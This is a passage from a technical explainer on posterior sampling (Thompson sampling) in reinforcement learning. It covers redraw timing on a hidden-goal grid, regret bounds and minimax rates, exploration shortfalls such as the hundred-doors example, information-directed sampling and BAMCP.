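| Sideways first | 3.4 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

The staircase spreads its routes over more of the grid, so fewer of them overlap with long lines of untested cells. The definition of Thompson sampling doesn't specify how to choose among shortest paths, yet this choice changes the length of the search by about a fifth. An agent could do better by choosing whichever shortest path has the most untested cells, but it would then be planning its exploration, which Thompson sampling does not do.

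### When to draw again

The other choice is what the agent does once it knows that its drawn goal is wrong. The average candidate is 4.6 steps from the start, so an agent that keeps its draw until the end of the first episode spends about ten of the 15 steps standing on a cell that is usually empty. Two different random cells in the grid are about 3.3 steps apart, so the agent could have made about three more trips in that time.

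At least three versions are reasonable. The agent can keep its draw whatever happens, as in PSRL. It can keep its draw but stop if it comes across the real goal. Or it can update its belief at every step and draw again as soon as the posterior rules out the drawn goal, which also makes it stop at the real one. The table applies each version to the run above, with the same three draws in the same order.

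| Version | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the draw | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.4 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Keep the draw, but stop at the real goal | −1.5 | −1.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 18.2 |
| Draw again once the drawn goal is ruled out | 4.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 35.8 |

In the last version, the agent reaches (4, 2) on step 4 and (1, 4) on step 9. It then heads for (3, 5) and meets the goal on step 11. An agent that knew the goal from the start would earn 42.4 over the four episodes. This is a single run, but stopping at the goal also helps on average. Over all possible goals and first draws, with the sideways-first rule, an agent earns an average of −0.77 in the first episode if it keeps its draw and 0.70 if it stops at the goal.

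An agent that draws a new guess only when the current one is refuted keeps each guess until it has tested it, so it doesn't waver like an agent that draws at every step. *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2014) makes the timing of draws a setting of the algorithm, so an agent that redraws within an episode can still reasonably be said to use Thompson sampling.

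### What the published baselines do

Zintgraf and colleagues and Dorfman and colleagues both compare learned agents with exact Thompson sampling in this grid. Neither paper specifies which shortest path the Thompson sampling agent takes, and they describe the draws differently. Dorfman and colleagues write that the agent will "randomly choose an un-visited possible goal at each episode". Zintgraf and colleagues write that posterior sampling in general draws periodically, for example at the start of an episode. They then write that the agent in the grid takes the shortest route to the drawn goal and draws another from the updated posterior, which could mean immediately or in the next episode.

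Zintgraf and colleagues' results suggest that their posterior-sampling agent draws a new goal as soon as it has tested the last one, making several trips per episode. They report average reward over all possible goals, and by the sixth episode this agent matches one that knows the goal. That would be very unlikely with one trip per episode. Five of the candidates lie exactly four steps from the start, and a shortest path can cross only one of them, so even the luckiest draws need five trips to test the whole grid. The average is 10.3 trips with the sideways-first rule and 12.6 with the staircase, so many agents would still be searching in the sixth episode, and the average reward would be visibly below the optimum.

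If that is right, and if Dorfman and colleagues' program does what their text describes, the two papers use the name "Thompson sampling" for baselines of quite different strength. Dorfman and colleagues score their agents on the first four episodes, where the difference between the baselines is large. A learned agent that explores the same way in both papers could then beat "Thompson sampling" by a wide margin in one and a narrow margin in the other.

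Anyone who rebuilds the comparison should also check its length, because the first version of Zintgraf and colleagues' paper in one place gives the training horizon, four episodes of 15 steps, as 45 steps. They corrected this to 60 in the 2021 journal version.

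## What has been proved about how fast it learns?

The main proofs about PSRL bound its Bayesian regret. They use the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled MDP and the true one have the same distribution. The repair of Lazy PSRL used the same fact.

Let $M_*$ be the true MDP, $M_k$ the one the agent draws before episode $k$, and $\mathcal H_k$ everything it has observed by then. The posterior describes what $M_*$ might be, and $M_k$ is a draw from that posterior. So for any bounded function $g$ that depends only on the history and on one MDP,

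$$\mathbb E[g(M_*)\mid\mathcal H_k]=\mathbb E[g(M_k)\mid\mathcal H_k].$$

The regret in episode $k$ is $V^*_{M_*}-V^{\pi_k}_{M_*}$. The optimal value $V^*_{M_*}$ is the awkward part, because it belongs to a policy that nobody knows and that the agent may never follow. Osband and colleagues apply the identity to it. On average it equals $V^*_{M_k}$, which is what $\pi_k$ would earn if $M_k$ were true, so

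$$\mathbb E\big[V^*_{M_*}-V^{\pi_k}_{M_*}\mid\mathcal H_k\big]=\mathbb E\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{M_*}\mid\mathcal H_k\big].$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the agent overestimates its own policy. In the first episode on the hidden-goal grid, an agent that knew the goal would earn 11.07 on average over the 21 possible goals. The PSRL agent predicts the same average for its plans, because it draws its goal from the same 21 cells, but it earns only −0.77. Its regret and its overestimate therefore both average 11.84. The two can differ in a single episode. In the run described earlier, the real goal was worth 10.6 and the drawn one 11.7, so the regret was 12.1 and the overestimate was 13.2.

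### Errors one step at a time

The overestimate can be split into errors about single steps. Suppose the agent is in state $s$ with $h$ steps to go, and $\pi_k$ chooses action $a$. The error in the drawn model at that point is

$$e_h=R_k(s,a)-R_*(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big[P_k(s'\mid s,a)-P_*(s'\mid s,a)\big]V_{k,h-1}(s'),$$

where $R_k$, $P_k$ and $V_k$ are the rewards, transition probabilities and optimal values in $M_k$, and $R_*$ and $P_*$ are the true ones. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $\pi_k$ in one model from its equation in the other, step by step, gives

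$$V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{M_*}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h\Big],$$

with the average taken over the states the agent visits in the true environment.

The two-state example illustrates the sum. The agent drew a model in which action b leaves state 1 with probability 0.62 instead of the true 0.3. In that model, state 2 is worth 1.18 more than state 1 with two steps to go, so the error at the first step is 0.32 × 1.18 = 0.378. At the second step, the agent is still in state 1 with probability 0.7, where the error is 0.32, which contributes 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224. It is in state 2 with probability 0.3, where the error is 0.30 because the model has action a staying there with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, which contributes 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.090. The last step adds no error because nothing follows it. The total is 0.378 + 0.224 + 0.090 = 0.69, which is the difference between the 1.35 the agent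 predicted and the 0.66 it could expect under the true probabilities.

The agent's false beliefs about a state reduce its reward only if it visits that state. If it visits often, those beliefs can't last, because every visit adds data.

### From errors to a rate

To bound how fast the errors shrink, Osband and colleagues' 2013 proof borrowed UCRL2's margins of error, though PSRL itself never uses them. The set of MDPs within the margins depends only on the history, so by the identity the drawn MDP is as likely to be in it as the true one. When both are in the set, their transition probabilities for an action tried $N$ times in a state differ by a total of order $\sqrt{S/N}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $H$, so the error at that step is at most of order $H\sqrt{S/N}$.

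A state-action pair tried $n$ times contributes $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n<2\sqrt n$ to the sum. There are $SA$ pairs and $T=KH$ steps in total, so the sum is at most $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying this by $H\sqrt S$ gives a Bayesian regret bound of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for any prior. The bound grows as the square root of the number of episodes, so running four times as many episodes halves the bound on average regret per episode.

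The margin includes a factor of $\sqrt S$ to cover errors in all $S$ probabilities at once, but the agent's plan depends on a single number, the average value of the next state. If the values were fixed in advance, the error in that average would be about $H/\sqrt N$, regardless of the number of states. Osband and Van Roy proved in 2017 that PSRL's errors shrink at this rate when the prior on transitions is a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state and action. The bound then falls to order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, a fivefold improvement for 25 states.

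Regret bounds for optimistic methods also carry over to PSRL. If a standard argument based on confidence sets proves that an optimistic method's regret is at most $f$, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about $2f+2$. This holds even if the optimistic method is impractical to run.

They suspected that the true rate was better still, $\sqrt{HSAT}$, and tested this in simulations. An agent had to move right at every step along a chain of $N$ states, in episodes of $N$ steps, for $N$ up to 100. The number of episodes needed to bring average regret below 0.1 should grow as $N^5$ under the 2013 bound, $N^4$ under the 2017 bound and $N^3$ under the conjecture. PSRL's learning times grew almost exactly as $N^3$, while UCRL2's grew as $N^5$. The results supported the conjecture, although it did not cover these chains, which were designed to be hard and were not drawn from the agent's prior.

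### The minimax rate

A lower bound limits how much such proofs can be improved. If transitions and rewards may differ from one step of the episode to the next, every method has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ in some environment. If they stay the same, the agent can pool its data across steps, and the bound is $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, or equivalently $\sqrt{HSAT}$ with $T = HK$. Each bound is the *minimax rate* for its setting, the slowest growth in regret that any method can guarantee. The bounds also apply to Bayesian regret under the worst prior, because the hard environment in the proof is drawn at random from a distribution that can serve as a prior.

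Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that unmodified PSRL reaches the minimax rate, up to logarithms, for every prior. Their bound for step-dependent MDPs is

$$\text{BayesRegret}(K)\le C\sqrt{SAH^3K\,\beta_KL_K}+C\,S^2AH^2\,\beta_KL_K,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\beta_K$ and $L_K$ are logarithmic factors. A version for step-independent MDPs has $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ as its leading term, which settles the 2017 conjecture.

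The words "every prior" matter because useful priors often link one part of the environment to another, as the list of possible goals does in the hidden-goal grid. The 2017 bound doesn't cover such priors, since it assumes that learning about one state and action reveals nothing about any other.

The obstacle was that the drawn transition probabilities and the drawn values come from the same model. The agent plans for that model's errors as though they were opportunities, so one can't treat the values as fixed in advance. Goo and Hong get round this by inserting $\hat p$, the frequencies of next states that the agent has actually observed:

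$$(P_k-P_*)V_k=\underbrace{(P_k-\hat p)V_k}_{\text{drawn model}}+\underbrace{(\hat p-P_*)V_*}_{\text{true model}}+\underbrace{(\hat p-P_*)(V_k-V_*)}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Here $V_*$ holds the optimal values in the true MDP. Because these values are fixed, though unknown, ordinary statistics bounds the true-model term without a factor $\sqrt S$. The identity also helps bound the drawn-model term. For any candidate MDP, one can test whether its optimal values have nearly the same average under the observed transition frequencies as under its own transition probabilities. The true MDP passes this test with high probability, and by the identity the drawn MDP passes with the same probability.

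Only the mismatch has to be bounded for all possible values at once, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$. In the two-state example, suppose the agent had tried b five times in state 1 and seen two jumps before making the same draw, so that $\hat p$ is 0.4. The first-step error of 0.378 then splits into 0.260 for the drawn model, 0.110 for the true model and 0.008 for the mismatch. The mismatch is small because it is the product of the error in the frequencies and the error in the values, and both shrink as the agent learns.

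### Why the variance stays small

Statistical error depends on how much the next state's value varies. For a fixed policy in the true environment, the one-step variances in value and reward add up to the variance of the episode's total reward. With values up to $H$, this is at most of order $H^2$. Bounding each step's variance separately by order $H^2$ would give a looser total of order $H^3$ per episode. The variances can't all be that large, because an agent that falls into a bad state early has little reward left to lose later.

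The error at a step is of order $\sqrt{\text{variance}/N}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these errors is at most the square root of the product of the total variance, $KH^2$, and the sum of all the $1/N$. A step-dependent MDP has $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step, and each contributes about $\log K$ to the sum of the $1/N$. The leading term is therefore $\sqrt{KH^2\cdot SAH}=\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, apart from logarithms.

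For the mismatch, bounding the variances of $V_k$ and $V_*$ separately would again allow $H^2$ in every episode, and the extra $\sqrt S$ would then spoil the rate. Goo and Hong instead bound the variance of the difference $V_k-V_*$ directly. In each episode it is at most $2H$ times the sum of the one-step errors and the regret, so it vanishes as the agent learns. This puts the errors on both sides of the inequality, roughly

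$$x\le a+\sqrt{bx},\qquad\text{which implies}\qquad x\le 2a+b.$$

Here $a$ has the minimax rate and $b$ is of order $S^2AH^2$. The mismatch therefore adds to $b$, which hardly grows with the number of episodes.

Goo and Hong also prove a bound of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ for MDPs whose transition probabilities combine known features using $d$ unknown weights at each step, provided the agent knows the rewards. This bound does not depend on the number of states. Both results assume exact draws from the posterior and exact planning.

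### The bounds on a small grid

In the five-by-five grid, $S=25$, $A=5$ and $H=15$. Once rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent's total reward and its regret can each be at most 15 per episode, or 90 over six episodes. The table compares this maximum with the leading term of each bound, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Analysis | Priors covered | Leading term | Value after 6 episodes | Episodes until it is below 15 per episode |
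|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Any | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | 7,955 | 46,875 |
| Osband and Van Roy | Independent | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | 1,591 | 1,875 |
| Goo and Hong, step-dependent | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | 1,591 | 1,875 |
| Goo and Hong, step-independent | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ | 411 | 125 |

All four values are far above 90, so the bounds give no information about the first few episodes, which are the ones that matter in this grid. The terms omitted from the table make the bounds even looser. In the step-dependent theorem, $S^2AH^2$ alone is 703,125, which does not fall below the trivial limit until after 46,875 episodes.

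PSRL's actual regret is far smaller than the theorem's bound. If it keeps each draw for the whole episode and moves sideways first, it loses about 52 in the grid's own units, averaged over the 21 goals. It loses nothing after finding the goal, so this total doesn't grow with more episodes. The bound is larger because the theorem has to hold for priors under which the agent must learn about each state separately, whereas here only the location of one cell is unknown. The theorem's rate describes how regret grows in the hardest large problems. It doesn't predict a learning curve, and reaching it doesn't make PSRL Bayes-optimal.

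### Guarantees for a fixed environment

Osband and colleagues point out that PSRL's regret is also limited in environments with low prior probability. If a set of environments has prior probability $p$, the average regret within it is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $p$. For the grid, the regret for any single goal is at most 21 times the average. The limit is weaker with a continuous prior, because each exact environment has probability zero.

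A *worst-case* bound holds in every environment of a given class. The identity cannot be used to prove one, because when the true MDP is fixed, nothing guarantees that the drawn models are as good as the real one on average. A run of pessimistic draws could keep the agent away from the best policy. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022) changes the algorithm to prevent this. For each state and action with enough data, the agent draws a number of transition models roughly proportional to $S$ from a deliberately widened posterior. The planner may then use whichever model is most favourable, which makes it likely that the planned value is at least as high as the true optimum.

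Agrawal and Jia study a setting without resets. They assume that the right policy can take the agent from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average, where $D$ is the *diameter* of the MDP. With high probability, regret over $T$ steps is then at most of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the same as for UCRL2, while the lower bound for this setting is $\sqrt{DSAT}$. An earlier version of the paper, *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017), gave the stronger bound $D\sqrt{SAT}$ for long runs. Other papers still cite that bound, but the journal version doesn't repeat it.

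Agrawal and Jia don't know whether the extra draws are necessary or only make the proof easier. Goo and Hong note that two other modified forms of posterior sampling, one with added optimism and one that uses posterior quantiles, reach the minimax rate in episodic problems.

### Finding the best policy

Regret is the wrong measure when rewards during learning don't matter. For example, an engineer testing a controller in a simulator might care only about which policy to install at the end. In that case, the agent explores for as long as it needs, stops, and recommends a policy that must be optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$.

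Thompson sampling is poorly suited to this task because it rarely tries options that are probably bad. When the posterior probability that an arm is best has fallen to 1%, the agent pulls it only about 1% of the time, even if testing that arm is the quickest way to find out which arm is best. The problem can be worse in an MDP. In one test environment, the best action in the start state rarely leads to certain other states, while inferior actions lead directly to them. To learn what to do in those states, the agent has to take actions it has already found to be inferior.

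*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) uses the posterior differently. Its algorithm, PIPS, takes the following steps in each episode.

1. It computes the best policy for the MDP estimated from the data.
2. It draws MDPs from a widened posterior until it finds one in which that policy is not optimal. This is the *challenger*.
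3. It updates its exploration policy to favour states and actions where the estimate and the challenger differ most. Now and then it explores a randomly chosen state and action instead, so that it neglects nothing.

It stops when a long enough series of draws produces no challenger. Kone and Jamieson prove that the expected number of episodes is about $\log(1/\delta)/\Gamma_M$ for small $\delta$, and that no method can do better. $\Gamma_M$ is the information per episode that the best exploration policy can gather against the alternative environment hardest to rule out. Dividing $\delta$ by ten therefore adds about $2.3/\Gamma_M$ episodes.

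In simulations, PIPS identified the optimal policy more reliably than its competitors, including PSRL, and its lead was largest in the environment just described. The proof of optimality applies only as $\delta$ approaches zero and assumes a single optimal policy. For ordinary values of $\delta$, it gives no explicit dependence on the number of states, actions or steps.

### A wrong or unknown prior

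The Bayesian bounds assume that the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior. If the prior is wrong, the sampled and true MDPs no longer have the same distribution, and the proofs fail at the first step. A mild error may do little harm, as PSRL's results on RiverSwim suggest. A prior that gives the true environment zero probability is a more serious problem. If the goal in the grid were next to the start, where the prior rules it out, the agent would eventually collect a reward that is impossible under every hypothesis it considers, and updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

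An agent that faces many similar tasks can learn the prior as it goes. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) studies this for bandits. An unknown prior generates new average rewards for the arms in each task, and the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible priors. Before each task, it draws a prior from this distribution and runs ordinary Thompson sampling with it. After the task, it updates the distribution using the results.

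The same analysis also bounds the loss from a wrong prior. If two agents use normal priors of the same width, whose means differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for each of $A$ arms, their expected total rewards over $n$ pulls differ by at most order $An^2\varepsilon$. One factor of $n$ appears because the agents could first choose different arms at any pull, and the other because a single different choice could affect all later pulls. With two arms and 200 pulls, the bound is $80{,}000\varepsilon$, which is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0025, because above that it exceeds the total reward the agent could lose.

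Over $m$ tasks, the bound on the extra regret from having to learn the prior grows as $An^2\sqrt m$, while the regret of an agent that knows the prior grows in proportion to $m$. The extra regret per task therefore tends to zero, but the bound guarantees only a very slow decline. With the settings of Kveton and colleagues' normal-reward experiment, and ignoring constants, the bound on the extra regret would become the smaller term only after more than 90 million tasks. The experiment itself ran 20 tasks of 200 pulls each, and after only a few tasks the agent's regret per task was barely higher than that of an agent that knew the prior. Its advantage over an agent that never learns the prior shrank when tasks varied so much that knowing the prior helped little.

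## How far does it fall short of the best possible exploration?

Every policy that PSRL follows is optimal for some environment that the agent still considers possible. An optimal policy for a known environment never includes an action whose only use is to provide information, because there is nothing left to learn, so a Thompson sampling agent never chooses such an action. The Bayes-optimal policy can include one, because its expected reward includes the later reward that the information will bring.

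### One hundred doors and a sign

Suppose a reward of 1 is behind one of 100 doors, each equally likely, and stays there in every episode. In each episode, the agent has time either to open one door or to walk down a side passage and read a sign that names the right door. The agent knows all this except which door is right.

In every environment the agent can draw, the best policy is to walk straight to one particular door. The agent therefore opens one door per episode and rules out the empty ones. On average, it opens 50.5 doors, including the right one, so it misses the reward in 49.5 episodes. An agent that reads the sign first misses the reward in one episode. The table shows the average total reward.

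| Episodes available | Thompson sampling | Reading the sign first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 9 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 950.5 | 999 |

The Bayes-optimal policy is to read the sign first if at least two episodes remain. With only one left, the agent would have no time to use the information. Even if the trip to the sign took ten episodes, it would be worth making with only eleven left.

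Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use a bandit with the same structure, in which one arm never gives the highest reward but its reward reveals which arm does. They note that optimistic methods ignore such an arm too, since its upper confidence bound is never the highest. In their more practical example, a shop recommends several products at a time to a customer whose tastes it doesn't know. If it knew the customer's type, it would offer only products for that type, so Thompson sampling tests one type at a time. Offering ten products, each suited to a different type, would test ten types at once.

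### Why the long-run guarantees allow this

The agent loses the 49.5 episodes only once. They amount to 5% of the possible reward over 1,000 episodes and 0.5% over 10,000, so average regret per episode still tends to zero.

The minimax rate doesn't rule out this waste either, because it describes the hardest environments, which have no signs. For a bandit with $A$ arms and $K$ pulls, the rate is $\sqrt{AK}$. With 100 doors that is $10\sqrt K$, which is at least $K$ for the first 100 episodes and at least 100 from then on. Thompson sampling's regret is never more than $K$ and never more than 100, so it stays within this rate. A method can therefore achieve the minimax rate and still have almost fifty times as much regret as necessary.

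In the long run, Thompson sampling approaches the optimal value in some settings where the Bayes-optimal policy may not. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies discounted rewards and a countable list of possible environments, which need not be Markov. It proves that in every environment on the list, the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero. Bayes-optimal agents generally don't have this property, because they stop exploring when the expected benefit no longer seems to justify the lost reward. If the agent can recover from mistakes, Thompson sampling's regret also grows more slowly than time.

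For example, suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, the other gives 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and each step's reward counts 5% less than the previous step's. Starting from a uniform prior, a Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the unknown arm again if its first two pulls fail. An arm with a true success rate of 0.6 fails twice in a row 16% of the time, and the agent then loses an average of 0.1 on every later step. After the same two failures, a Thompson sampling agent would still choose the unknown arm with probability 1/8.

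### An upper bound for Thompson sampling agents

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, measure the weakness in tasks that split exploration from exploitation. The agent gets one episode to explore a new task $\mu$, in which reward doesn't count, and then has to earn as much as it can in the episodes that follow. Its score is

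$$J=\mathbb E_{\mu,\tau}\big[V(\tau;\mu)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is everything it saw while exploring and $V$ is the reward it can then expect in task $\mu$.

To find out how well Thompson sampling could do, they calculated the expected score of an agent with the exact posterior and an optimal policy for every task. This is an upper bound for agents, however well trained, that draw one task and follow its policy throughout the exploration episode. Even this score fell short of the best exploration in all three kinds of task they designed.

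| Task | What the agent doesn't know | What Thompson sampling does | Best exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | Where each of four coloured buses goes | Rides the bus it guesses will reach its goal | Touches a map, or rides three buses if there is none |
| Cooking | Which ingredient each of three fridges holds | Visits the fridges it guesses it needs | Looks in every fridge |
| 3D rooms | Which of three colours of object to collect | Collects an object of the guessed colour | Walks round a barrier to read a sign |

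Riding one bus narrows the 24 possible arrangements of the buses to six, while touching the map narrows them to one. In the 3D rooms, the right object brings 1 and a wrong one −1. If the agent collects one object per episode, it guesses the right colour during exploration one time in three, and then scores 1. Otherwise it has to choose between the two remaining colours and scores 0 on average. This gives a bound of 1/3 on its average score, compared with 1 for an agent that reads the sign.

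Liu and colleagues' own method, DREAM, pays the agent for information while it trains. One policy learns to solve each training task from a code $z$ for that task, and a penalty on the information in $z$ removes whatever the policy doesn't need. A second policy learns to explore, and its reward at each step is

$$r_t=\log q(z\mid\tau_{t+1})-\log q(z\mid\tau_t)-c,$$

where $\tau_t$ is what the agent has seen by step $t$, $q$ is a learned estimate of the code's probability and $c$ is a small cost per step. An observation therefore earns reward to the extent that it makes the right code more probable. With the 100 doors, an empty door would multiply the probability of the right answer by 100/99, and the sign would multiply it by 100.

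DREAM learned to touch the map and scored 0.8, the best possible. It was also the only method tested that learned to read the sign. When the grid contained extra buses that were never useful, DREAM wasted its exploration on them unless it had the penalty.

The test favours this kind of exploration because reward in the first episode doesn't count, so reading a sign isn't penalised. The bound also depends on when the agent draws a sample. An agent that drew again after taking a wrong bus might have time to ride another, and could then exceed the bound, though it still wouldn't go to the map.

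### Exploring when too little time remains

Thompson sampling can also explore too much, because the probability that an arm is best doesn't depend on how many pulls are left. In the two-pull problem described earlier, it therefore did worse than never trying the unknown arm, and the loss can be much larger in other problems.

Suppose there is no sign, and the agent knows that door 1 always gives a reward of 0.9. It also knows that one of the other 99 doors gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but not which one. Since door 1 can't be the best, Thompson sampling never opens it and searches the others. With 50 episodes, the search earns 12.9 on average, while staying with door 1 earns 45. With enough episodes to finish, the search earns on average 49 less than the number of episodes, so it does better than staying with door 1 only if there are more than 490.

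Russo and colleagues describe the same problem for a gambler who is waiting for friends and expects to have fewer plays than the machine has arms. He would do better to keep playing the best of the first few arms he tries. They note that a quickly changing environment has a similar effect, because what the agent learns soon goes out of date. One remedy is *satisficing* Thompson sampling, which looks for an action close enough to the best. With a tolerance of 0.1, door 1 would already be good enough. But someone has to choose the tolerance, and the right choice depends on how much time is left.

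### Weighing regret against information

Russo and Van Roy's remedy for the missed sign is *information-directed sampling*. At each step the agent chooses the probabilities $\pi$ with which it takes each action so as to minimize

$$\Psi_t(\pi)=\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}.$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the expected regret of the next step, and $g_t$ is the information the agent expects to gain about which action is best. This gain is the expected fall in the entropy $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the posterior probability that action $a$ is best.

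With 100 doors, the belief has an entropy of $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. Opening a door has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields only 0.08 bits on average, so its ratio is about 12. Reading the sign has a regret of 1 but yields all 6.64 bits, so its ratio is only 0.15 and the agent chooses it.

The ratio also leads to a regret bound. By definition, the expected regret at each step is $\sqrt{\Psi_t g_t}$. The agent can't gain more information in total than the entropy $H_0$ of its first belief, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

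$$\mathbb E[\text{Regret}(T)]\le\sqrt{\overline\Psi\,H_0\,T},$$

where $\overline\Psi$ is the average ratio. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) used the same approach to prove bounds of the best possible order for Thompson sampling in several kinds of bandit. At any given belief, information-directed sampling has a ratio at least as low, so it inherits these bounds. In problems with a sign its regret can be far lower, although the inherited bound is the same.

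It also did better on average in ordinary bandits without signs. Russo and Van Roy ran 2,000 simulations of each problem below. In the last two, they used a simpler measure of information based on variances.

| Problem | Average regret: information-directed | Average regret: Thompson | Exceeded in 5% of runs: information-directed | Exceeded in 5% of runs: Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, rewards 0 or 1 | 18.0 | 28.1 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
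| 10 arms, normal rewards | 58.4 | 69.1 | 158.1 | 126.5 |
| 30 arms with shared features | 29.2 | 38.0 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

With normal rewards, its worst runs were worse than Thompson sampling's, so the lower average came with more risk.

It also needs much more computation. With ten arms and rewards of 0 or 1, a decision took 0.011 seconds, about 440 times as long as with Thompson sampling. With 70 arms it took 0.19 seconds, more than 6,000 times as long. The method doesn't use the time remaining either, so it doesn't solve the problem of exploring too late.

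Russo and Van Roy designed the method for problems in which each decision immediately produces an observation. In an MDP, the agent may need several steps to reach a sign, and the first of those steps teaches it nothing. Treating a whole policy as one action would solve this, but even if the choice in each cell stays fixed during an episode, the five-by-five grid has $5^{25}$, or about $3\times10^{17}$, policies, which is too many for the agent to compare one by one.

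### Searching over beliefs

Another remedy is to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy directly by searching only the more promising parts of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Guez, Silver and Dayan developed one such method, *Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning* (BAMCP), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Before each real action, the agent runs many simulations and builds a tree of possible histories. Each simulation has four steps.

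1. The agent draws one MDP from its current posterior.
2. It simulates the future in that MDP. At each history $h$ in the tree it takes the action with the highest $Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(h,a)}$, where $Q$ is the average reward that followed this action in earlier simulations, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much the search favours actions it has seldom tried.
3. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it adds it and completes the simulation with a simple default policy.
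4. It updates the averages along the path.

When the planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, observes the result and starts again.

Like PSRL, BAMCP draws complete environments, but it doesn't choose a separate policy for each. It stores average returns by history, so draws with the same history share them. Before the agent reads the sign, opening door 37 finds the reward in only one draw out of 100. After a simulated sign names door 37, opening that door always finds it, because every draw that produced that sign has the reward there. The search can therefore find that reading the sign is valuable.

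The simulations don't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree, because draws that make a history more likely also reach it more often. In the two-state example with a uniform prior, draws with a high jump probability produce more simulated jumps, so the average jump probability among draws that reach the history "jumped once" is 2/3, as Bayes' rule gives. Guez, Silver and Dayan prove that this holds in general, and that the estimated values approach those of the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows.

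In the Loop problem, where the optimal policy earns 400 in 1,000 steps, BAMCP earned 387.6 and Strens's method earned 377. BAMCP roughly halved the shortfall from the optimal policy, using up to a quarter of a second per step. In the Maze, BAMCP earned 965 in 20,000 steps, while Strens's method earned only 750 in an easier version that told the agent the layout. A Maze run takes over eight hours at BAMCP's limit of 1.5 seconds per step. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) states that BAMCP has come close to the best results in a range of other environments.

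The search has no guarantee for a limited number of simulations, and it can go wrong for a long time when the best policy lies in a part of the tree that looks poor at first, as it does with the sign. In early simulations, the agent opens a door more or less at random after reading the sign, so reading it looks like a wasted episode. The search has to find the right door separately for each of the 100 possible messages, which can take up to 10,000 simulations that continue past the sign.

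Tree search can nevertheless need less computation than PSRL when the environment is very large. Guez, Silver and Dayan also tested BAMCP on an infinite grid, where PSRL could neither sample a complete MDP nor plan in it exactly. BAMCP samples only the parts that a simulation visits.

### When the shortfall is small

Thompson sampling is optimal in the 100-door problem if there is no sign and no known door. Every untested door is then equally likely to be right, and opening one reveals only whether that door is right, so no order of search is better than another. More generally, Thompson sampling loses little when trying a promising option is also the best way to learn about it and enough time remains to use the result.

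Bandits with independent arms are close to this case. For rewards of 0 or 1, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in *Thompson Sampling* (2012) that Thompson sampling's regret eventually grows at the slowest rate any consistently good method can achieve. The difference between 18.0 and 28.1 in Russo and Van Roy's simulations shows that there is still some room for improvement after 1,000 pulls.

Liu and colleagues note that many standard tests for agents that learn to explore also have this property. In one, a simulated robot must find out how fast it should run, and the best it can do is try different speeds. A high score on this test is little evidence of whether an agent would read a sign. The hidden-goal grid has no sign either, but an agent that plans its route can still do better there than Thompson sampling.

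## How is it approximated in continuous environments?

The state of a simulated robot arm can consist of 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and each action of seven. The agent almost never meets the same state twice, so a table of counts would have one observation in each entry it used and none in the rest. Backward induction would have to cover infinitely many states. The agent therefore needs a posterior that lets it apply what it learns in one state to similar states, and a substitute for exact planning. Both can introduce errors that exact Thompson sampling doesn't have.

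If an agent can first train on many related tasks, its neural network can learn to guess the task from a little data and to act well for each guess. Otherwise, the agent has to build its posterior from the environment it is in. That posterior can describe how the environment works or, more directly, how much reward each action will bring.

### Practising on related tasks

The best-known method of the first kind is PEARL, introduced by Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* calls it a landmark and a frequent benchmark for later methods. PEARL represents each task by a short list of numbers, $z$, which stands for whatever distinguishes that task from others, such as the position of a goal or the weight of a limb.

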